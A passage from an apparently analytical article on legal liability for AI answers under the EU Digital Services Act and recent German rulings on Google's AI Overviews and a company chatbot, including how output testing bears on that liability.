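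Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) favor a broader reading in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of these. Even if it isn't, they think the risk assessment would have to examine how OpenAI trains the model and how ChatGPT selects and cites sources.

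The European Commission's wording allows both readings. Its full press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable", any related system. The user figures don't settle the matter either. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users, well over the threshold, but according to PYMNTS, a spokesperson had confirmed that its published EU figures count only the use of search.

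The narrow reading would be difficult to apply in testing. A model often decides whether to search, so the law could cover a question on one occasion but not the next. OpenAI could also reduce its legal duties by making the model search less, which would leave users with more answers from memory and fewer sources to check. It makes more sense to assess the whole process from question to answer, including any decision not to search.

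The designation will also help outsiders test the system. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. This could include data that outside studies have lacked, such as how often ChatGPT searches and which sources it uses for real questions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the same right to study how AI Overviews affect news sites.

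### German rulings on AI answers

The Digital Services Act regulates how companies manage risk, while German courts have been deciding who is responsible for a particular false answer. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction to the publisher whose name Google had linked to scams. The injunction forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

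Under German law, a search engine generally has to act on ordinary search results only after someone reports an obvious violation. LG München I refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because it considered them Google's own statements. The overview had answered "yes" to the query, arranged the material under its own headings and given advice. Above all, it contained claims that were not in any of the linked pages. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher.

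Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the author of a statement is still responsible for it even if it can be disproved. Search Arena's votes support the court's view of how people read these answers, since irrelevant citations did not make users less likely to prefer an answer. Google told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that it designed the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web, but in this case the cited pages did not connect the publisher to the other companies.

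The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, automatically if necessary. Xu and colleagues' software did this, so the court was right that it is possible. It should be relatively easy to detect when a source never mentions the company in question. Checking every answer before display would cost more than checking a sample before release, but it suits this kind of fault better because no test set can include every company and person whom an overview might defame.

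But a developer that tests only whether answers match their sources could still lose in court. Some of the claims, such as that the publisher ignored written inquiries, may have come from customer reviews. Because these claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough to do that.

Two other decisions help show how far the principle extends. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the Munich ruling with one from Berlin on June 1, in which a perfume brand objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations. Google won, partly because the text closely followed the linked results. That case concerned trademarks, a different legal question, but it suggests that staying close to the sources reduces legal risk. On May 12, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a beauty-treatment company over false statements by its website's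 chatbot. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

The Munich ruling gives developers a reason to prevent false answers, but this kind of injunction doesn't depend on fault, so even a company with excellent tests can lose. Careful testing would matter more in a claim for damages, which under German law generally requires intent or negligence.

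Google's changes to the overview didn't remove the risk of repetition either, because the court could not rule out that the system would produce the same claims again. A few searches that don't reproduce the claims are poor evidence that it won't. By the rule of three, even 300 such searches would be consistent with a recurrence rate of up to 1%. Google could have removed the legal risk of repetition by formally promising to stop and accepting a penalty if it failed, but it would first need to be confident in its correction.

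Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the Munich ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews if it holds, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure assumes an overview on every search, and most errors don't damage anyone's reputation, so it overstates the threat to the product. A company might still respond by withholding answers about possible scams, including accurate warnings. Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for DW. The Hamm ruling was not final as of June either, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.
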